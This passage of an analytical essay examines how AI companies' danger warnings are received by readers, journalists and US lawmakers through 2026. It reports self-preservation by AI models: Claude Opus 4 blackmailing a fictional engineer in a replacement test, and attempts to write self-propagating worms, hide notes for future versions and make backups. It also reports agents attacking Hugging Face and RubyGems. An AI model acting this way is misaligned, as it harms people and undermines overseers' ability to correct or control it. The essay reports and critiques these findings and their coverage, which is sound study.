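If *m* is zero, the warning multiplies the odds by 8 and the probability of danger rises from 5% to 30%. If *m* is 25%, the multiplier is about 2.6 and the probability rises only to 12%. If *m* is 100%, the probability stays at 5%, so a reader who is certain that the warning is advertising should ignore it. Many cynics go further and conclude that there is no danger, which would make sense only if companies with harmless models issued warnings more often than companies with dangerous ones.

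### Warnings that attract

Psychologists have known for decades that a warning can make a product more appealing. Wren's *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* summarizes three experiments on violent television by Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996). Warning labels increased people's interest in violent programmes, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General. People who tend to resist being told what to do were particularly interested in the labelled programmes. Labels that advised "viewer discretion" as well as saying a film contained violence attracted people more than labels that only mentioned the violence.

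Bushman and Stack's materials probably made the effect easier to find. Participants read one-paragraph descriptions of invented films, with the warnings in capital letters between asterisks. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, used more realistic materials. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real DVDs or games, with or without the usual small symbols for age limits, violence, sex and bad language. The symbols did not make the products more attractive. Gosselt and colleagues also cite a 2003 meta-analysis in which warnings had an average effect size of 0.25 among males and almost none among females. In that analysis, the warnings' appeal declined after the age of about 22, and most legislators are well above that age.

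A system card resembles the purely informative label, since it describes a danger without telling anyone to stay away. Withholding a model is closer to making it forbidden fruit. Gosselt and colleagues mention commodity theory, which predicts that people value something more when it is unavailable or hard to get. A company that declares a model too dangerous for general release both warns people about it and makes it scarce. But these experiments measured how much people wanted to watch or play something, and a person can be curious about a model without overestimating what it can do.

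Time may matter more than scarcity. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people in Israel ads with or without a warning about side effects, then offered to sell them the product. In the first study, 71 smokers could order cigarettes for delivery within a day or in three months. In the second, 74 women could buy artificial sweetener straight away or two weeks after seeing the ad.

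| Average number of packs ordered | Ad without warning | Ad with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, delivery within a day | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Cigarettes, delivery in three months | 0.87 | 5.16 |
| Sweetener, bought immediately | 5.50 | 0.33 |
| Sweetener, bought two weeks later | 0.80 | 2.92 |

The warning put people off at first, but after a delay it increased sales. Steinhart and colleagues think that a warning draws attention to the side effects but also makes the advertiser seem honest, and that over time people think less about the side effects while the impression of honesty remains. In another of their studies, on a hair-loss drug, men who evaluated the ad two weeks later rated its trustworthiness 4.88 out of 7 if it had included a warning and 3.35 if it hadn't. The warning made no difference to trust when men rated the ad immediately after seeing it.

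Most groups in these studies had fewer than 25 people, and several of the differences barely reached statistical significance. A few enthusiastic buyers could have produced the average of 5.16 packs. The finding about memory is more convincing. One hundred women tried to recall the sweetener ad, some within minutes of seeing it and others days later. About 21% of the immediate recollections were general, such as having seen a warning, compared with 63% of the later ones.

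Something similar could happen with frontier AI. System cards also present benefits and dangers together, and months may pass before a reader chooses a chatbot or forms an opinion on a bill. By then, they may remember only that the company was frank. That would help the company's reputation, whether or not anyone there planned it, but it wouldn't help a reader who needed to know what the tests found. The comparison is weaker for the most serious risks. The ads presented heart disease or weight gain as a drawback of something the buyer wanted, and few people would think of human extinction that way.

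### Distrust doesn't correct the estimate

Readers who suspect a company's motives still have to decide how much to adjust for them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount advice too little even when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest, and that disclosing the conflict can make the advice worse.

Their experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar from a distance for about ten seconds, and then guessed its value. They earned more for closer guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group a note in large type told the estimator about this incentive. Cain's dissertation on the same research, *The Dirt on Coming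 Clean*, gives the averages.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

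Once advisers knew that the estimators had been warned, they exaggerated about twice as much. Cain suggests that some were compensating for the scepticism they expected, and that others felt entitled to mislead people who knew about their incentive. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was too little to offset the $4 increase in the advice. The average guess in the last column almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses became more scattered and less accurate. In a second experiment, on house prices, people were better at the task, and advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure.

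*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) shows that distrusting advice may not protect people from being misled by it. In the first experiment, advisees estimated the number of filled dots in a large grid, with help from an adviser who profited if they guessed too high. When advisees learned about this incentive, their trust in the advice fell from 3.48 to 2.98 out of 5. Yet they overestimated by 100 dots on average, compared with 14 when they didn't know, because advisers exaggerated more when the incentive was disclosed.

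The harm to listeners doesn't always appear. The later study *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found little or no evidence of it, as did Sunita Sah's 2019 replication. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that laboratory results disagree, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

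The estimators knew from the note beside the coin jar that the adviser wanted a high guess, so they at least knew to adjust downwards. An AI company may want both to exaggerate a danger, to impress investors or shape regulation, and to play it down, to avoid lawsuits and keep selling. Readers who know that the company has an interest in the answer therefore still don't know which way to correct its claims. Suspicious readers may adjust in whichever direction suits what they already believe.

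### GPT-2, criti-hype and Mythos

People have accused AI companies of advertising through fear since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company published a small version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two computer science graduates built a similar model that August. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

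Although GPT-2 is very weak by current standards and the headlines look silly in hindsight, OpenAI had warned about what people might do with the model, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes. There is also some evidence that the concern was sincere. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, as constantly insisting to colleagues that their work was too dangerous to release. The bigger problem was that most readers could judge the danger only from OpenAI's description and a few samples it had selected, so they had no good way to tell whether the company was being cautious or boasting.

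Critics of technology can add to the hype without meaning to. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He complained that critics often accept companies' grand claims about their products and turn them into warnings. If an advertising company boasts that it can control what people buy, for example, the critic warns that it can control what people think, and neither shows that the advertising works. He argued that such criticism flatters the industry and distracts from real, more ordinary problems.

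Vinsel's argument is a good reason to check a claim of danger, but not to reject it. A campaigner who repeats a sentence from a system card adds no evidence for the claim, but someone who cites an independent test does, even if the result agrees with the company's marketing.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics saw a repeat of GPT-2, with a company promoting a product by saying that the public couldn't have it. This time, however, a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, had tested the model and recorded the 3 successes in 10 simulated attacks described earlier.

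That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had invented the danger, but it doesn't show why Anthropic restricted the release. The company may have been worried about cyberattacks and also pleased with the attention. People argued about which motive was the real one, but they could have settled that without learning anything about the security of their own networks.

### Sacks and Alexander on the companies' motives

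David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has made the best-known case against Anthropic's warnings. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website sympathetic to him, he said in May 2025 that Amodei had a pattern of publicizing "the most sensationalist version" of legitimate concerns. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks worries that expensive rules would keep out smaller competitors. In August 2026 he compared proposals for testing models before release to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices known for their queues.

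Sacks makes two claims that need different evidence. One is that Anthropic exaggerates. In May 2025 he accepted that people could legitimately worry about superintelligence escaping control, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm. That argument is weaker now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, although those break-ins were far from a catastrophe.

The other claim is that Anthropic wants rules that hurt its rivals. Anthropic replies that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers, and California's main duties do apply only to large ones. This doesn't fully answer Sacks. In an essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block the training and release of models and limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. That limit would probably help whichever companies were ahead when it began, and a start-up that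 was exempt while small could face the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

Anthropic could benefit from what it proposes, but Sacks offers little evidence that it makes the proposals for that reason. The proposals would also restrict Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks because of worries about security and alignment. A delay like that is better evidence of sincerity than another essay because it sets the company back, though outsiders can't easily tell how much. Sacks isn't neutral either, since venture capitalists generally prefer light regulation of the companies they invest in.

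ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, points to other possible motives, including the midterm elections and the money that AI companies and their investors hoped to make from selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that individual readers aren't easily distracted, but they didn't test the effect on what journalists or officials choose to work on.

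Alexander replied to all of these theories in an October 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, calling them "clearly false" for three reasons. First, independent experts are just as worried as people at the companies. Second, the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. Third, frightening the public would be a very stupid way to carry out any of these plots.

As evidence that companies did not invent concern about AI, Alexander cites a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, reporting that more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. This is a slight overstatement, since the survey's summary gives a range of 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. But even 38% is far too many to explain by company publicity. Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo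 left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, meanwhile, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. These examples make it hard to believe that the concern is a corporate invention, but they are less useful for judging how common it is, because Alexander chose them to make a point.

His second argument is also strong. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology, and Sam Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. Elon Musk is a weaker example, since he had already invested in AI companies when he said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon". These records are good evidence that the men believe in the danger in general. They aren't evidence that a particular warning, about a particular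 model in the month before a share sale, is accurate, because sincere people can also exaggerate, and their sincerity can make the exaggeration more persuasive.

Alexander's third argument depends on the audience. A warning that scares voters might still reassure a bank that wants a careful supplier, or excite an investor. Anthropic's prospectus was full of warnings, yet its shares sold above the expected price. Gioino (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Amodei has credited the company's emphasis on safety with winning over corporate customers. Frightening people could therefore help the company commercially even if it made the company unpopular.

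Overall, Alexander has the stronger argument about whether the warnings are a plot. Sacks is right that the companies could profit from them, and that readers should check a company's policy proposals separately from its claims about danger. Neither man's argument establishes how likely the dangers are. To judge that, readers need the test results, whatever Amodei's motives.

### How many people believe the warnings

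No published poll seems to have asked people directly whether they believe AI companies' warnings about their own models, and why. The closest evidence comes from related questions, such as those in the Verasight survey described earlier. Few respondents thought the companies' proposed regulations were mainly meant to protect the public, but large majorities still worried about the main dangers. The worried respondents may have believed the companies' warnings, or formed their opinions from films, news or their own use of AI.

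Polls on trust in AI can't settle the question either. Gioino cites a Quinnipiac poll that found more than three-quarters of Americans trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, and a Gallup survey that found nearly half of adults under 30 thought it did more harm than good. She partly blames Amodei for this, arguing that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger. By the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in advertisements because these might make passengers think about crashes.

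Amodei denies that warnings by AI executives caused the public's distrust, and says that the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised. The polls can't settle this disagreement, because data centres, job losses and hacking incidents may also have affected public opinion. Even if Gioino is right about marketing, her advice would suit an industry that outsiders already inspect. If AI companies stopped mentioning danger before outsiders could measure it, the public would know less about the risks, though the companies might become more popular.

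A better poll would show everyone the same test result and vary only whether the company, a rival or a government institute reported it. It would then ask separately how capable the model was, how dangerous it was, and what the source stood to gain. If people thought the model was more capable but no more dangerous when the company reported the result, that would be good evidence that they had taken the warning for advertising.

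### Whether compulsion helps

A legal duty to disclose should make a warning look less like a boast. If every large developer has to report its test results, publishing a report doesn't show that a company wanted attention, so *m* in the formula above should fall. This is an inference, because no experiment appears to have compared voluntary and compulsory versions of the same AI warning.

Steinhart and colleagues tried to compare voluntary and legally required product warnings in their pilot studies, but the comparison failed because most participants didn't believe that any company would issue the warning voluntarily. Warnings about AI may be different because executives volunteer them in essays and speeches. Readers therefore have more reason to ask about the motive, and learning that the law requires a warning might change their answer more.

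The closest successful comparison is the third experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, in which 248 advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Disclosing that choice was compulsory for some advisers and voluntary for others. Advisees gave advisers without a conflict an average trust rating of 3.91 out of 5 under both rules. Advisers who had accepted one averaged 2.86 under the compulsory rule and 2.80 under the voluntary rule. Making disclosure compulsory therefore had almost no effect on trust, although only 34 advisers in the two groups had accepted the conflict. The disclosures were also about how advisers were paid, and a duty to report a danger might work differently.

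More encouragingly, only 16% of advisers in the experiment accepted the conflict of interest when they had to disclose it, compared with 39% when nobody would find out. But an AI company can't turn down its main conflict of interest, because it makes its money from the model it is describing.

Mandatory disclosure also leaves the wording to the company. If novices completed six of ten laboratory steps with a model's help and five of ten with only the internet, the developer could report those figures or write that its model "can already improve a novice's performance on tasks relevant to biological weapons". Both statements would be true, but the second would be much better publicity. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could apply to exaggeration as well as concealment, but a company that believed its dramatic claim could rely on the exception for reasonable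 statements made in good faith.

Official backing might even make a model seem more impressive, as the Surgeon General's name on warnings made violent television more appealing. The laws also don't require the essays, interviews and speeches that provoked most of the accusations of advertising. A company can file a sober transparency report while its chief executive continues to warn in public about the end of the world.

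## How disclosed findings reach the press and lawmakers

Few people read system cards, so most learn about the findings from journalists, who report only a few of them. Before a finding reaches a legislative committee, it may pass through a reporter, a headline writer, a campaigner and a staff member, and any of them can leave out the explanation of how significant it is.

### Louder and quieter signals

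*The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), by Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues, gives the standard account of how news of a danger spreads. It compares scientists, reporters, campaign groups, government agencies and friends to electronic amplifiers, because they receive the news, strengthen some parts, filter out others and pass on the result.

In their account, amplification happens in two stages. First, information spreads, and its effect depends on how much of it there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it sounds and what its words bring to mind. Second, society responds. People interpret the news through mental shortcuts and their own values, groups take sides, and some treat the event as a sign of worse to come. These reactions can lead to further effects such as lawsuits, lost sales and demands for regulation, which may reach companies that had nothing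 to do with the original event. The same process can also weaken a signal, so that people hear little about a serious danger.

The word "amplification" implies that there is a correct level of attention, but for most risks nobody knows what it is. Researchers can also use the framework to explain almost any reaction after the fact, which makes it hard to test. A system card removes part of the problem because anyone can compare the press coverage with what the testers reported and see what journalists left out, although the card can't settle how dangerous a model is.

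### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to about 120 pages. About half a page describes a test in which Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer, and this became one of the most widely repeated findings about any AI model.

The test worked as follows.

1. Anthropic's testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company, and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.
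2. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair.
3. They built the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. It had no other way to improve its chances of survival.

The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when, according to the emails, its replacement was more capable and shared its values. It did so more often when the replacement seemed to have different values. Anthropic did not report that higher rate or the number of runs behind the 84% figure. Earlier Claude models had also used blackmail, though less often.

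Anthropic attached important qualifications to the result. When the model had ethical options, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. Its extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" and did not seem to reflect its ordinary behavior, and it nearly always described them openly. The testers found little evidence of hidden goals and concluded that their concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

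A reader could easily find it confusing that Anthropic called an action rare a few pages before reporting that it happened 84% of the time. Both statements can be true if the action was common in one carefully built scenario and rare across all the testing, but Anthropic left readers to work this out. A reporter on a deadline would prefer a striking number to a vague word like "rare".

### Three reports of the same test

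*Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) covered the test for Fortune the day after the model's release. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* also described it. Each article included different parts of Anthropic's account.

| What Anthropic reported | Nolan in Fortune | Axios | The Decoder |
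|---|---|---|---|
| The situation was invented | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in the headline |
| Blackmail in 84% of runs | "Most" scenarios | "Multiple occasions" | Yes |
| This happened even if the replacement shared the model's values | No | No | Yes |
| Testers told the model to consider long-term consequences | Yes | No | No |
| The only options were blackmail and acceptance | Yes | No | No |
| The model preferred ethical means | Yes | Partly: it "did start with less drastic efforts" | No |
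| Earlier models did the same, less often | No | No | No |
| Extreme actions were rare, and not apparent in ordinary contexts | No | No | No |

All three reports kept the engineer, the threat and the model's motive, the parts that make a story, but left out most of the conditions a reader would need to interpret the result. Nolan did best, calling the test "highly contrived", but gave no rate. The Decoder gave the exact rate, 84%, but didn't explain that the model had only one alternative. That omission is probably more misleading, because the figure looks like a measurement of how the model generally behaves.

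The headlines in Fortune and The Decoder both read like reports of a real event, but the engineer whom the AI blackmailed was fictional. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought that an AI had blackmailed a real person.

Axios left out other qualifications. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version of Opus 4, found that the model had tried to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself. Axios quoted this finding but cut the end of the sentence, where Apollo added that the attempts would probably not have worked in practice. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards only as a precaution, but Axios wrote that the company considered the model "so powerful" that it needed them.

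The Decoder seems to have merged two further scenarios. It reported that a model, believing it had escaped from Anthropic's servers, made backups and recorded its "ethical decisions" without prompting. The record of decisions came from a different scenario, and the testers had told the supposedly escaped model to continue operating independently.

Three articles are too few to show how the press generally covers system cards. But Nolan included most of the important conditions, so a short article has room for them. Errors can also grow as a story is retold. By late 2026, Kommersant was reporting the blackmail as a real event.

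### A rate in a test and a rate in use

The 84% figure is the probability of blackmail given a very unusual situation. To estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use, someone would also need to know how often such situations arise, and what the model does in milder ones:

rate in use = sum over all situations of (how common the situation is × how often the model blackmails in it)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that people give a model a million office tasks. Ten of these happen to resemble Anthropic's test, with a threat of replacement, a compromising secret and no honest way out. Another 1,000 involve a threat of replacement and a secret, but the model can object honestly, and it chooses blackmail 1% of the time. It never blackmails anyone in the remaining tasks. The expected number of incidents is

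10 × 0.84 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 8.4 + 10 = 18.4

That is about 0.002% of tasks. More than half of the incidents come from the milder situation, which the 84% figure doesn't describe. If situations like the test were ten times as common, the total would rise to 94 incidents. Only one of the four numbers in this calculation comes from Anthropic's test, and the other three are invented.

A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring. At 18.4 incidents per million tasks, a model that handled a billion tasks would produce about 18,400 incidents. Situations like the one in the test could also become more common as companies give AI systems more access to their email.

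The rate might be inaccurate even for the situation tested. An implausible story might lead a model to treat the test as fiction and play along, and signs of a safety test might lead it to behave better than usual. Anthropic admitted that another of its scenarios stretched "the limits of plausibility".

The test is still useful because it shows that the model can choose blackmail without anyone asking it to, and researchers can run the same scenario on different models to see whether the behaviour is becoming more common. Anthropic reported that it was. None of the three articles mentioned this comparison with earlier models, although it is one of the few things the test could establish.

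### What makes officials pay attention

Officials may not care about a finding even when the press covers it widely. About two weeks after the blackmail stories, a reporter for Fortune (2025) attended two AI events in Washington and heard nobody express worry about the test. Speakers talked mainly about national security and beating China. The crowd at a technology exhibition may not be typical of Congress, but the test clearly drew less concern at these events than it had in the press.

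Researchers at Rutgers (2024) suggest that the intermediaries who most influence lawmakers may be people who already work in government, because they have regular access and established relationships. In the project they describe, state legislators with scientific training would brief their colleagues. If the researchers are right, one well-informed legislator might make more lawmakers aware of a disclosure than a dozen articles would.

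Experiments on policymakers have mostly tested responses to research findings and general information, not to risk disclosures. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), the experiment closest to AI risk, compared stories with expert information. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and stressed either technological competition or ethics.

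One of the stories in Schiff and Schiff (2024) was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers measured engagement by whether offices clicked on the links, or registered for or attended a webinar for legislators. Compared with the background message, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Despite this difference, the researchers concluded only that stories worked as well as expertise.

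Ethical and economic messages did equally well. Offices in legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, which suggests that disclosure may do the least for legislatures with fewer resources, where help is most needed. Offices in states with less AI policy experience were also more likely to respond.

Clicking takes very little commitment, so the experiment shows how to get legislators' attention, but not what they believed afterwards or whether their beliefs were accurate. A misleading account of the blackmail test might have attracted as many clicks as a careful one.

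Schiff (2024) found in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* that federal policymakers followed the public's interest in AI, but only when the public was discussing its economic side. If this still holds, public alarm about rogue models might influence Congress less than public alarm about jobs.

### How officials change their minds

Officials who read the evidence may still give it the wrong weight. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Government officials, aid staff and researchers estimated the effect of a development programme, saw the results of a study and then estimated the effect again. The size and precision of the results varied at random.

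They compared people's answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

A precise study has a small variance, so *k* is large and the estimate should move a long way. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study then finds an effect of 10 points. If the study's standard deviation is also 2, *k* is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5 and the new estimate should be 7. If the study's standard deviation is 6, *k* is 4 / (4 + 36) = 0.1 and the new estimate should be only 4.6. An official who ignored precision might use a *k* of 0.3 in both cases and arrive at 5.8, which is too low for the more precise study and too high for the less precise one.

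People made roughly this mistake. They paid too little attention to confidence intervals, and responded more to results that were better than they expected than to worse ones. Vivalt and Coville calculate that someone with both biases could expect a programme's effect to be almost 10% larger than the evidence warranted. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect would also be 31% too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than officials, but officials started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

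Giving people the sample size worked better than giving them the equivalent confidence interval. This favours reporting the result of the simulated cyberattack described earlier as "3 of 10 attempts" rather than "7% to 65%", although ideally a report would give both.

At the workshops, 162 of the 526 eligible people took part, mostly during coffee and lunch breaks. They had chosen to spend a week learning about evaluation, so ordinary legislators would probably do worse. The bias towards good news may also not apply to AI. A large effect is good news for someone who runs a school programme, but in a weapons test it is bad news for almost everyone.

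*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found no such bias among Brazilian officials. In its first experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. Many were willing to give up part of a prize draw to see a study's results, which they valued at about $36 on average, and they valued larger studies more. On average, officials who saw the results moved their estimates towards them, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

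In their second experiment, which covered 1,818 municipalities, Hjort and colleagues invited a random group of mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research into letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was using the letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Because most of the invited mayors did not attend, being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average.

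A short briefing changed policy more than a year later, which is encouraging. But the letters were cheap, other places had already tested them, and a mayor could introduce them without anyone else's vote. A system card describes a problem without offering a ready-made solution, and one member of Congress can't adopt a policy alone.

Surveys of US officials from before the current laws show that support for regulation can rise quickly without being based on much knowledge. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

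Only 30% of the officials felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes for the change in opinion, but if ChatGPT caused it, officials were reacting to a product they could try themselves, not to a disclosure of its risks.

### Panic and irritation in 2026

Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that leaders across the government had already been "spooked" by the abilities of the latest models before the autumn, after Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, but that there were still no new federal rules weeks later. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that President Trump then postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken to him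 shortly beforehand.

The second cycle began with an actual attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack. In early August, Axios wrote in *AI's manifesto war* (2026) that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had turned the companies' essays on superintelligence into "an urgent policy battle".

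Congress reacted much more strongly to a post on X. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Axios, September 11) that dozens of members had since called for urgent action. He credits Coxon with starting the frenzy and doesn't mention Hugging Face.

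The word "panic" in the Axios headline exaggerated the alarm in Congress, much as earlier headlines had amplified the blackmail test. Congress has 535 voting members, most of those who spoke up were Democrats, and the House planned to meet for only four more days before the election. House leaders showed little urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually undermine a person's credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me".

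By October the mood had changed, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described lawmakers and staff in both parties as wishing that AI executives would talk less and build their products safely. The headline's "please shut up" was Axios' own summary, and the named politicians had different complaints. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno objected to Dario Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary". Republican Senator John Curtis thought the industry was bad at explaining the benefits of AI. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna complained that executives expected the public to accept some harm in return for those benefits.

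Administration officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had told them too little. Amodei met Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a blog post the following evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. This official wanted earlier notice of specific incidents, while Moreno wanted fewer general warnings.

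### Bills, investigations and hearings

By December 4, Congress had not agreed on a federal law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) described several bills and drafts, some bipartisan. The main ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules and a "kill switch". Lawmakers disagreed about whether federal rules should override state laws. Democrats were to take control of Congress in January, and many had already said they would deal with AI then.

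Not every response followed from the same event, or from any disclosure at all.

| Response | When | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI | Early September | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan for a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | September | Followed Coxon's warning |
| Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a select committee on AI | September | Followed Coxon's warning |
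| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill | Lieu promoted it in September | Unclear; they may have written it earlier |
| House Democrats' private meeting and Sanders's briefing for colleagues | September 15 and 16 | Warnings from Coxon and AI executives |
| Khanna's letter proposing a binding treaty with China and international inspections | September | Unclear |
| Voluntary accord between Trump and company leaders | September 29 | A mixture of incidents, executives' warnings and political pressure |
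| Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Public by the end of September | Began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack |
| Moreno's letter to Amodei | October | Amodei's public statements |
| Senate questioning of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang | December 3 | A security matter involving China |

AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) covers Hawley's investigation and the September briefings, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes Khanna's letter. The order of events is only weak evidence of cause, particularly for Sanders, who would probably have wanted to restrict AI anyway. For example, the trade commission's investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to earlier Axios reporting, even though it looks like a response to the attack.

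### Which disclosures made a difference

Hawley's investigation is the clearest case of a response to a disclosed incident, because it concerned a particular company and attack. OpenAI's openness doesn't deserve all the credit, though. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence would have been risky for OpenAI once it knew that its agents were probably responsible.

Coxon's warning seems to have produced the broadest reaction, although it contained no new test result or incident. Kasperson and colleagues would expect several of its features to amplify it: the claim was simple and dramatic, Coxon had given up money to make it, and Coxon's colleagues quickly repeated it. It also came from outside the laws' formal whistleblower channels.

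Members of Congress may have been reacting to more than Coxon's post, so their response doesn't show that personal warnings matter more than evidence. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) lists other news from the same few days. Anthropic announced that it had stopped several scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another software service, RubyGems, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Altman and Amodei made public statements about slowing down. Congress also usually takes a break in August, so September may have been members' first good opportunity to react. Coxon's post might have had much less effect if the July attack hadn't made it believable.

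Wimbish and Dayen think this "mass panic" was a terrible setting for making policy and that existing laws would be enough. They are right that a week of panic is a bad time to write a complicated bill, but existing laws wouldn't have given officials the early notice they wanted in October.

None of the responses in the table clearly followed from a document that a transparency law required. Large developers should have been publishing transparency reports under California law since January, but the press accounts of the political reaction don't cite any. As explained earlier, the law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

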